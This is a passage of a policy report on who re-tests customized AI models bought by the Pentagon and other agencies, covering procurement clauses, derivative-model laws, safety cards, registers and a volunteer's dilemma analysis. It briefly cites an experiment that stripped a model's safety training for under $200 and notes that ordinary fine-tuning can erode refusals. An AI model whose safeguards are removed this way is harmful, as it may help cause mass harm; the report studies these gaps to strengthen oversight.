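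Even a complete set of the developer's tests would miss most of what the model had learned. The tests could show that the customized version still refuses to help with a nerve agent, but not whether it had learned a mistake from an intelligence report. Suppose an old report lists a building as a barracks and the building later becomes a school. An analyst can correct the file if the model looks up reports when it answers, but if the model learned the report in training, the error is in its weights, and adding a correction to the files may not override it. Testers would need questions based on the classified data, including facts that have changed since the training, and only the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could write them.

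Secrets could also reach the wrong people inside the government. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, warned that staff might learn things they weren't cleared to know if the whole department used the same model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Software that searches documents can check a user's clearance before it opens a file, but a trained model can't restrict access this way because what it learned from secret and less secret documents is mixed in the same weights.

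Testers could look for such leaks by planting invented secrets in the training data and then trying to extract them through an account with a lower clearance. If the model revealed a fake code name, it could probably reveal real ones, but a failure to extract any wouldn't prove that the real ones were safe. It would be safer to give each model only to people cleared for everything in its training data. The Pentagon might then need several models instead of one, and each would need its own tests.

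The plan was still under discussion in March, and neither report gave a start date. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies for classified networks allow this kind of training.

If the training goes ahead, it will conflict with the push for new models within 30 days. Each time the developer releases a better model, the Pentagon will have to repeat the classified training and the tests that follow it, or else choose between an older model trained on classified data and a newer one without that training.

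## Rights to test in government contracts

The Pentagon can order its own staff to test a model, but it can't make a company hand over what the test requires unless a contract or law gives it that right. Buyers usually have to negotiate these rights before the purchase, because a company has little reason to grant them for free afterwards.

### What a right to use leaves out

Suppose an intelligence unit buys a customized model to summarize reports, and in June its analysts notice that the summaries have started leaving out dates. The unit needs access to the exact version its analysts use, with the same instructions and filters, because the commercial product might not have the same fault. It also needs the May version to tell whether anything got worse. If the company had to give notice of changes, the unit would know where to look first. The developer's earlier results, with the prompts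 and scoring rules, would show whether the model ever handled dates well, and logs would show which reports cause the trouble. Once the unit finds the fault, it needs permission to warn other users and a remedy, such as going back to the May version or withholding payment.

A right to use the model provides very little of this. The unit's staff could do some limited testing by typing in prompts. But the company could replace the May version without warning, keep its own test results private and forbid the unit from sharing its findings, all without restricting anyone's use of the model.

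### The White House purchasing rules

The most complete testing rights in federal policy don't apply to most of the systems described so far. They come from two memoranda on AI that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It requires them to stop or pause "high-impact" uses that don't meet its minimum requirements, according to National Law Review, although it allows waivers.

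The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), requires agencies to test a product before choosing it, as far as practicable. Their contracts must then let them evaluate it regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time for this. Agencies must use their own test data, which should resemble the data in actual use and stay hidden from the vendor so that the vendor can't train on it.

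An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead. It must then supervise closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must also describe the vendor's test procedures and can't stop the agency from disclosing them or the results "internally". OMB didn't add a right to publish, and it isn't clear whether "internally" allows one agency to warn another.

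The terms on updates are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It also tells them to consider asking for notice of new features. OMB doesn't say who pays for any of this, so vendors will presumably add the cost of access to their prices.

The memorandum doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, or AI bought as a component of a "national security system". Under federal law, that category includes classified systems and those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The memorandum therefore doesn't apply to Claude Gov or OpenAI's models on classified networks. It may partly cover ChatGPT Mil, because the legal definition makes an exception for some routine administrative systems, such as payroll. The Pentagon could therefore have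 a firmer right to test a chatbot that drafts personnel memos than a model that helps prioritize targets. It could still choose to copy OMB's terms into its classified contracts.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. In March 2026, soon after the government's break with Anthropic, it released a draft AI clause (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The draft gave the government a very broad right to use AI products and an unusually strong right to test them.

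GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have allowed the use of an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, without requiring the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. Presumably, a supplier would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy but could have left trained refusals in place.

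The government could run automated tests at any time, with its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The supplier had to provide the tools and interfaces for this, and the government could keep its test questions secret. The draft didn't specify who would pay for the computing, which could matter for a large test on a service that charges by use. If the system performed badly, the government could suspend it until the supplier fixed the problem. But the supplier owed decommissioning costs only if the agency ended the contract over the draft's "unbiased AI" principles, so failing a safety test wouldn't have made it liable for them.

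Before replacing a model, the supplier had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions together for 30 days if the update was major, or 15 days if it was minor. Testers could then compare the two versions, but they would still need the base model to measure the effect of customization.

If a change weakened the system's guardrails, the supplier had seven days after identifying it to report it, so an agency could rely on the altered system for a week before hearing about the change. The report had to describe how the supplier had evaluated the change.

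The draft also gave the government ownership of any model fine-tuned for it, but required the supplier to delete that model when the contract ended unless the government directed otherwise. An agency that forgot to ask for a copy would lose the version it needed to judge the replacement.

Suppliers objected to much of the draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a June revision scaled back the "any lawful" license and let contractors omit trade secrets from their documentation. A developer might well claim that its unpublished safety tests are trade secrets.

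GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that binds the agency's contracting staff until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal regulation. Under a GSA memo (2026), contracting officers decide whether to add such changes to existing contracts.

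The final clause kept the right to run automated tests, including safety tests. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can now suspend a model "at any time" and that the seven-day notice remains. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order.

The final terms give testers weaker rights to logs than the March draft did. The draft treated logs as government data, but Mondaq notes that the final definition of the system's output excludes them. A separate requirement may partly make up for this. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that searches documents or takes several steps on its own must provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records.

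The clause governs GSA's contracts, so a military office that orders a chatbot through GSA could benefit from it. It wouldn't automatically apply to a model that the Pentagon buys directly from OpenAI or Google. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its program of standing contracts, on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

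### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" language

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon said suppliers shouldn't restrict its use of AI beyond what the law requires. It planned to put "any lawful use" language in its contracts but hadn't published the wording by February, when Lee and colleagues wrote about it. They quote Defense Secretary Hegseth as saying the military won't employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

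The phrase "any lawful use" establishes who decides what the model may do, but not who may test it, when, or at whose expense. The same contract may cover testing in separate terms.

Removing a developer's restrictions, the issue in the dispute with Anthropic, makes testing more necessary. GSA's March draft at least gave the government both the right to use a product for any lawful purpose and the right to test it at any time. The published parts of the Pentagon's agreements contain no equivalent.

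### Rights to repair and upgrade

The Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on intellectual property in AI programs is more useful for testing, though testing isn't its main subject. It advises contracting officers on which rights to negotiate so that the military can use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. Roland Trope writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an analysis of the guidance for *Business Law Today*, that the Pentagon wants to be able to make changes with or without the original contractor. One aim, he writes, is to ensure that new training data "are not negatively affecting performance", which is very close to a reason for re-testing.

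The military learned the value of such rights from buying aircraft. Trope cites a 2006 GAO audit that found the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for systems including the C-17 and F-22, which limited their ability to change their maintenance plans and save money. A buyer that doesn't secure rights to AI test results could have a similar problem, perhaps within months, when the developer releases its next model.

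The guidance leaves the important choices to each negotiation, so who may test, when, and who pays will vary by contract. A right to modify a model, or to hire a second contractor to do it, doesn't include a right to the developer's tests. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check and monitor proprietary systems at all.

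Trope argues that the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic made a coherent strategy conflicted. Negotiating for test data depends on suppliers being willing to share it, and a company that expects to be punished in a dispute may share less or charge more.

### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements" for its 2025 prototypes with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Congress authorized this form of contract partly to attract companies that don't normally work for the government. Standard procurement regulations mostly don't apply to these agreements, which means they contain many of the usual defense contract clauses only if the parties add them.

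One example is the standard disputes clause, which Trope explains requires a company under an ordinary contract to keep working while a dispute with the government is unresolved. Suppose a model fails a Pentagon test and the developer insists the test was unfair. Without a similar clause in an other transaction agreement, the developer might be able to suspend the testers' access until the dispute is resolved.

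OMB's purchasing memorandum wouldn't have filled the gap in the original agreements, even without its national security exemption. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, but the Pentagon had announced the four awards that summer. The memorandum can also apply when an agency renews an older contract, but the exemption would still exclude classified work.

The flexibility of these agreements can also help testers, because negotiators can write more demanding test terms than any standard clause contains. OpenAI's agreement lists testing among the things the company must deliver. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has encouraged companies to use these agreements, according to Lee and colleagues. If they become the usual way to buy AI, the Pentagon should draft standard testing terms for them, because otherwise each negotiating team has to remember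 to ask for testing.

### When the developer isn't a party to the contract

An agency that buys an AI system from an integrator, such as Palantir, generally has rights against the integrator. The agency can require the integrator to test the assembled system, but the integrator can share the developer's test results only if its agreement with the developer allows it.

GSA tried to address this in March by making the contractor responsible for any company that supplied or operated the AI, even one that hadn't signed the contract. That gives the agency someone to hold liable, but not the information it lacks. The problem remains under the final clause. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that an integrator may depend on the model's provider to learn about changes the integrator must report to the government.

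The June draft used "flow-down" terms, which a contractor must copy into its agreements with suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that these terms would have applied to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including some outside the main contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the obligations unworkable for open-weight developers. This objection is reasonable, because a developer that publishes its weights may not know that a contractor has downloaded them. According to FedScoop, NVIDIA's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

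GSA largely accepted that argument. Under the final clause, the terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for protecting data, which is the clause's main purpose, but it works less well for testing. The terms would cover a developer that fine-tunes a model on an agency's documents, but they might not cover one that customizes a model with its own data and gives it to a cloud host, because that developer never handles the agency's data.

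Claude Gov is similar, since Anthropic can't see the prompts. If the Pentagon adopted GSA's rule for classified work, isolating a model from its developer could also weaken the Pentagon's claim to the developer's help with testing.

An agency can avoid this by signing a short testing agreement with the developer, or by requiring the integrator to obtain promises that the agency itself can enforce. Neither option works for an open-weight model whose developer has no contract with anyone involved. In that case the integrator has to do the comparison, using whatever test materials the developer has published.

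### An illustrative testing clause

The following clause is an illustration. The tools, the secret questions and the side-by-side trial come from GSA's March draft, and the disclosure of test procedures and the return to an earlier version come from OMB's memorandum. This report adds access to the base model, advance notice of every change, the division of costs and the developer's direct promise. Developers would probably resist sharing their original tests, so the clause lets them demand confidentiality.

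1. **Access:** The agency may test the exact version its staff use, at any time, with the filters on or off. The supplier provides the tools but doesn't see the questions.
2. **Comparison:** The supplier keeps the base model and each earlier version available for testing until the contract ends. Before replacing a version, it offers the old and new ones together for at least 30 days.
3. **Notice:** The supplier tells the agency before it changes the weights, filters or instructions. It may make an emergency repair first, but must report it within a day.
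4. **Earlier results:** The supplier provides its test results for the base and customized models, with the prompts, settings and scoring rules. The agency keeps them confidential if asked.
5. **Logs:** The agency keeps records of prompts, answers and system steps, and may give its testers access to them.
6. **Sharing:** The agency may share its findings with other agencies and the developer. It may publish an unclassified summary after giving the supplier 30 days to comment.
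7. **Failure:** If a version fails an agreed test, the agency may return to an earlier one or suspend use without paying. The supplier corrects the fault, and the agency tests again before resuming use.
8. **Cost:** The supplier pays for test access and for re-testing after changes it chose to make. The agency pays for its own staff and for re-testing after changes it requested.
9. **Subcontractors:** An integrator must obtain the same promises from the developer, in a form the agency can enforce directly. If an open-weight developer has made no such promises, the integrator compares the customized model with the published one and gives the agency the results.

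## Registering and reporting derivative models

A testing clause binds only the parties to the contract. A law could require a safety test from anyone who modifies a powerful model, even if the customer did not ask for one. Lawmakers would first have to decide which modifications should require a test, because developers and their customers change models constantly and most changes are harmless. California and the European Union have mostly relied on the amount of computing power used for the modification, which is easy to calculate but a poor guide to how a model's behavior has changed.

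### When a modified model counts as new

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with unusually detailed rules on modified models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 further operations, costing more than $10 million, would have become responsible as the developer of a new covered model.

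The bill called lesser modifications "covered model derivatives" and kept the original developer responsible for them. The term also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. But read literally, the bill counted a small fine-tune as a derivative only if it, too, cost more than $10 million, so a cheap one fitted neither definition. This was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley (2024) did not mention this condition when it summarized a July version of the bill. An integrator's version would usually have counted as a derivative anyway, because integrators combine models with other software.

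SB 1047 would have made the original developer plan for changes by other people. The developer's testing procedure would have had to assess whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and the developer couldn't have used a contract to shift its liability to a customer. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill also counted dangerous capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning. A developer would probably have had to fine-tune its own model in several ways before release and test the results. It wouldn't have had to test each derivative others made later, and it could hardly have anticipated the effects of classified training data.

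The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

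It isn't entirely clear how strictly the one-third figure applies. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's analysis, calls it a rule of thumb, but the Commission's FAQ presents it as the condition. The Commission's interpretation isn't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that a small fine-tune is a significant change if it removes a model's refusals. Until then, an integrator can reasonably rely on the Commission's figure.

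The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original developer later does to a model, or has done on its behalf, as part of the same model's life. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the developer has to keep assessing those risks throughout. It would therefore have to take its own fine-tuning into account in that assessment, while an integrator that did the same fine-tuning on its own and stayed under the threshold would take on no provider duties for the result.

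California's current law, SB 53, sets no compute threshold for modifications by the companies it covers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

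Each of these large developers writes its own test for "substantially modified" and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for not following it. A careful developer could choose a test based on behavior, such as any measurable increase in answers to dangerous requests, while a less careful one could choose a test that its customized models would almost never meet. SB 53 dropped the annual third-party audits in SB 1047, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, so there may be no outsider checking the developer's choice of test.

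The larger gap is that SB 53 covers only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. An integrator that starts with someone else's model isn't covered, however much it changes the model's behavior.

### A fine-tune far below every threshold

Suppose an integrator takes a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^21 operations on military doctrine and old intelligence reports. The fine-tuning takes about 0.001 percent of the original compute. At the prices implied by SB 1047's thresholds, it would cost roughly $300 to $1,000.

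| | When the modifier becomes responsible | Threshold compared with the example | Result in the example | Military or federal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | At least 3×10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | 30,000 times larger | The original developer probably answers for it | Gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract |
| **EU guidelines** | More than one third of the original compute | About 33,000 times larger | The integrator doesn't become a provider | The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes |
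| **SB 53** | Only if the modifier has itself used more than 10^26 operations | 100,000 times larger | Neither company has to publish a report on the integrator's version | Gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract |

The example involves much more training than these comparisons suggest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. If the model has 400 billion parameters, 10^21 operations are enough for one pass through about 400 million tokens, or roughly 300 million words. To reach the EU threshold, the integrator would need about 14 trillion tokens. Few contractors are likely to have that much specialist text, so a threshold at this level will rarely, if ever, apply to a model customized for one agency.

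Regulators sensibly use compute because a company can estimate it before training begins, and because it is a single number that lawyers and engineers can both work with. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", which seems fair when the aim is to identify companies building the most powerful models from scratch.

The number of computing operations used in training is a much worse proxy for the effects of a modification. Building a model's abilities takes enormous computing power, but changing which requests it refuses can take very little. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. The studies of ordinary fine-tuning found damage even when nobody intended it. Asking for a looser filter or rewriting the system instructions adds no operations to the count.

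A rule based on the type of change would work better than a lower threshold. If California set the threshold at 10^20 operations, it would catch the integrator in the example, but it would also catch a hospital that tuned a model on its discharge letters, and it would still miss the looser filter. A rule based on the type of change could instead require a short comparison with the previous version after any change to the weights or filters, and a longer test only if the results differed. The disadvantage is that nobody would know in advance whether the longer test would be needed. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this kind of predictability when it reviews the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

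### Military exclusions and federal contracts

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A customized targeting system would therefore be outside the Act even if the modification crossed the one-third threshold. The developer still has duties under the Act for a base model that it also sells to European businesses. A European defense ministry might benefit from the evaluations the Act requires for the commercial version, but it couldn't use the Act to demand a test of its own version.

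The California exceptions are narrower. SB 53 doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. A contract that didn't mention transparency reports presumably wouldn't conflict with the law, but one that made the customized model's existence secret would, so the Pentagon could cancel the reporting duty by adding a secrecy term. The exception covers contracts with the developer, so a secrecy term in an agreement between the Pentagon and Palantir alone might not release Anthropic or OpenAI from the duty.

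SB 1047 had a similar exception, under which the bill would still have applied to a model's other uses even if a federal agency had already used the model. The bill's definition of "person" left out government bodies, so an agency that fine-tuned a model itself, no matter how much, wouldn't have become a developer.

Other parts of SB 53 also limit what it could reveal about military models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer's assessment could ignore some of the harm a military customer might lawfully cause. Supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, which might exempt early prototypes. Developers can also remove information from their reports to protect national security.

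The redaction rule could still be useful because a developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. If OpenAI considered one of its Mission Models a substantially modified frontier model, and its contract didn't forbid publication, it might have to publish a report with most of the assessment redacted. Outsiders would at least learn that an assessment existed, which they don't know now.

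### A safety card that follows the model

A written record could follow a model through each modification even where no law requires a test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "safety card" for this purpose. The researchers examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, as of January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a document that describes the model, but only about three quarters of the cards included safety information. That share may be too high, because the researchers searched for keywords that included ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "availability".

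The maker of a model would use the safety card to record its lineage, including the exact version of the base model and any other models whose answers served as training data. Those other models matter because a contractor that trains its model on a commercial chatbot's answers may pass on some of the chatbot's refusals or mistakes, even without access to the chatbot's weights. The card would also cover how the maker trained the model's safety behavior, whether it compared the model with its base, and how the model responded to direct harmful requests, role-playing and gradual escalation.

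Anyone who modifies the model would have to update or replace the card. Chae and colleagues recommend re-evaluating safety after any fine-tuning, with at least a spot check of important scenarios, and marking which parts of the old card are still valid. If Scale AI had published such a card for Defense Llama, readers would know which version of Llama 3 the company used and whether it had compared the two models.

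The proposal puts lineage ahead of test scores, which are optional. Chae and colleagues argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems influenced it. That may be true, but the scores matter more for an agency about to use a customized model. Testers can use lineage to decide where to look for problems, but not to measure how much damage fine-tuning has done. The sample card also contains nothing about lawful military requests, so the Pentagon would need to add its own scenarios.

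The proposal is voluntary and covers only open-weight models from public repositories, so it wouldn't apply to Claude Gov or OpenAI's Mission Models. Makers would also evaluate their own models, which gives them a reason to leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits, checks by the hosting site, and removing models that people repeatedly misuse. They don't think the paperwork would be a serious burden, because the readers are engineers, not consumers who skip privacy notices. This is plausible for a defense contractor, but less so for a graduate student who uploads a fine-tuned model in their spare time.

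They would also rewrite Apache 2.0, the most widely used license for open-weight models, to require people who pass a model on to keep its model card instead of the copyright notice. This might attach the card to the model legally as well as physically. But it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, and a developer would rarely discover that a contractor had removed the card from a model on a classified network. The Pentagon could enforce the rule more easily by refusing to install any model without a current card.

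### Controlling access instead of tracking versions

Toh and Jain would restrict who can use a model more than how people can modify it. They propose three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work, and include defense in the top tier. People could use top-tier models only through approved organizations and under their own names. Their use would be recorded, and nobody could download the weights. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

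This scheme would cover the integrator in the example. A system's tier is the highest one indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, how independently it acts, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. A model intended for military operations would therefore go into the top tier even if the fine-tuning had cost only $300. Until its maker showed that it met the safety requirements, it would get only the narrowest access the tier permits, which would give the maker a reason to test it.

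The criteria may be too broad for defense work. A tool that summarizes aircraft maintenance manuals could fall under the same rules as one that ranks targets, though an assessor could presumably distinguish them by the consequences of a mistake. A more basic problem is that a log of who used a model doesn't show how the model had been modified by then. Toh and Jain include provenance among the top-tier records, but they don't describe a separate entry for each modified version. The scheme also does little about weights that are already public. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless.

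### What a government register could add

None of the three sets of rules would produce a list of modified military models. The EU comes closest, because providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the systemic-risk threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, anyone who modifies such a model heavily enough to become its provider must also notify the Commission. SB 1047, by contrast, did not require developers to file a new compliance statement for a derivative if they had already filed one for the original.

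Such a register would be useful when someone discovers a fault in a base model. Suppose a developer learns that its model sometimes misreads map coordinates written in a particular format, and military units are using forty customized versions of it. Without a register, the developer would have to contact every customer it knew of and hope that each integrator passed the warning on. With one, an official could find all forty versions in a few minutes and see which had been tested since their last change.

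Each entry could be much shorter than a safety card:

- the exact version of the parent model
- what changed, when, and who changed it
- the latest test of this version, with the date, the tester and the result
- the systems that use it

Registering derivative models wouldn't be much extra work, since the Pentagon already requires software teams that use AI to record their models and versions. Requiring a form for every small edit to the system instructions would be an unreasonable burden, but software could record those edits automatically, and staff could write entries only for changes to weights, filters or tools.

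Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a single list of the military's AI models and their known weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and few people would have clearance to read all of it. The Pentagon could divide the information, giving the developer only a code number and the parent version for each derivative while keeping the uses and test results on classified networks. The developer could then address its warning about map coordinates to a code number without knowing who was using the derivative. In some programs even the number of derivatives might be sensitive, and those programs would need a separate list.

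The government controls what runs on a classified network, so it could enforce rules on open weights there much more easily than on the public internet, where the usual complaint that nobody can enforce them is convincing. A program can calculate a digital fingerprint from a model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Administrators could block any model whose fingerprint wasn't in the register. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a change to the filters or instructions, so those files would need their own fingerprints. For a model running in a developer's cloud, the Pentagon would have to rely on the developer to report the fingerprint honestly or let someone inspect its servers.

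The hardest objection to answer is that people can fill in a register without testing anything. An office in a hurry could copy the parent model's results into the entry for the customized version, and a reader would see a complete record with a recent date. To make that harder, the register could tie each test result to the fingerprint of the version tested. If the fingerprint changed, the old result would stay on file but would no longer count, and the model's permission to run could expire after a set period unless somebody tested it again. This would establish that a test took place, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was good enough.

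## Why each party can assume that another has tested

Without a register or something like it, the developer, the integrator and the government customer can each believe that another has re-tested a customized model, and none of them has much reason to check.

A re-test takes computing time and staff, who need clearances if the work is classified. Whoever runs it normally pays for it, but others benefit too. If an integrator discovers that a model misreads dates, the developer can correct the fault for its other customers, and agencies that paid nothing for the test avoid the same mistake.

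Finding a problem can also hurt the party that tests. A developer whose customized model fails has to retrain it, and may lose the order or raise doubts about its commercial products. An integrator gets paid for delivering a working system, so a bad result late in the project means a delay and a dispute over blame. A Pentagon official has a 30-day deadline for fielding new models, and has to explain to superiors if a failed test makes the office miss it.

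There are also reasons to test. Military users depend on these systems, sometimes for their survival, and a scandal could hurt a developer's commercial business, which is much larger than its military business. But these reasons are strongest for failures that people would notice and trace back to the model.

On a classified network, outsiders and often the other companies involved cannot tell whether a test was kept secret or never run. An integrator that hears nothing about the developer's results may reasonably assume that they exist and are confidential.

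Contract wording can also let each party assume that another has tested. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) reproduces the testing requirement from OpenAI's classified contract, and the requirement doesn't specify who must do the testing. OpenAI's staff could think the Pentagon is responsible, while Pentagon officials could think the responsibility lies with OpenAI or whoever builds the weapon.

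### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analyzed a simple game with this problem. One volunteer is enough to provide something that benefits the whole group, but each player does better if someone else volunteers. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets the benefit. Diekmann linked this to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for people feeling less obliged to act when others could act instead.

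Suppose n equal parties each decide whether to test without knowing what the others will do. A test costs c to whoever runs it and is worth b to every party, where b is larger than c. Neither choice is always best, because a party that expects someone else to test saves c by not testing, while a party that expects nobody else to test gains b − c by testing.

If the parties have no agreement and all behave alike, the solution is a probability of abstaining, q, at which testing and abstaining are equally attractive. A party that tests gets b − c for certain. A party that abstains gets b unless all n − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). The two choices are equal when

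b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each party skips testing with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that none of the n parties tests is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose a test costs $1 million and is worth $4 million to each party, so c/b is 0.25. With two parties, each abstains 25 percent of the time, and the chance that neither tests is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25 percent. With three, each party is indifferent between testing and abstaining only if there is a 25 percent chance that both of the others abstain, so each abstains half the time. The chance that nobody tests is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, which is double the chance with two parties.

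| Parties (c/b = 0.25) | Each abstains | Nobody tests | Exactly one tests | Two or more test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 15.7% | 37.0% | 47.2% |

The fourth party could be the cloud host. As the number of parties grows, the risk that nobody tests approaches 25 percent, the ratio of cost to benefit. The parties also waste money, because about half the time at least two of them pay for the same test. On average each ends up with b − c, or $3 million, so it does no better with partners than it would by always running the test itself.

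The chance that none of three parties tests depends heavily on the cost of a test. If a tight deadline and a shortage of cleared staff doubled the cost to $2 million, that chance would rise from 12.5 to about 35 percent. If sharing the developer's test suite cut the cost to $160,000, the chance would fall to 0.8 percent. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate how often real contractors skip tests. In laboratory versions of the game, people tend to volunteer more often than the formula predicts.

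### Where the game stops fitting

The formula gives odd results when the parties are unequal, as the real ones are. Suppose only a developer and an integrator are involved, and c/b is 0.1 for the developer, which already has the tests, and 0.5 for the integrator. Each party's chance of abstaining has to keep the other indifferent, so the developer abstains half the time and the integrator only a tenth of the time. It's hard to believe that the party that can test more easily would be more likely to skip the test.

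The game has another solution, in which the developer always tests and the integrator never does. Neither can gain by switching alone, and the developer is the obvious choice to test because everyone knows it already has the tests. This works well when the developer can run the test, but a test that needs classified documents could go undone because everyone expects the developer to run it.

The effect of group size is also less certain than the table suggests. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, found that if players dislike unknown odds, adding players may make it less likely that anyone volunteers in small groups but ensures that someone does in larger ones. Three or four parties would usually count as a small group, so the result for larger groups probably does not apply here.

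The developer also finishes before the integrator starts, and the agency comes last. If the agency could see that nobody had tested, it would do so itself, provided the test was worth more to it than it cost. Expecting this, the companies could leave the work to the agency, which has the least time and usually lacks the base model and the original tests. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyzes a version of the dilemma in which players watch each other and decide how long to wait for someone else to act.

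Usually, though, the agency can't see what the companies did. This makes the situation more like Diekmann's game, in which players "do not know what the others have done" (Bergstrom, 2012, *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*). Rights to see earlier results would help even if they didn't make any test cheaper.

Testing by one party isn't enough, because tests of the model, the system and its operational use find different faults. Even if all the parties are conscientious, they can leave something untested when one of them wrongly believes that another's test covered it.

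### Ariane 5: tested by itself and on another rocket

On June 4, 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to guidance software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the guidance unit before launch. It did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an old requirement from Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed five times faster. A value related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit number the software tried to store it in, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the guidance unit's error data as flight data and swung the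 engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

The supplier had tested the unit rigorously against its specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification. The engineers who simulated the whole flight had planned to include the real units. In 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins instead, partly because they considered the units already "fully qualified at equipment level" and partly for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals.

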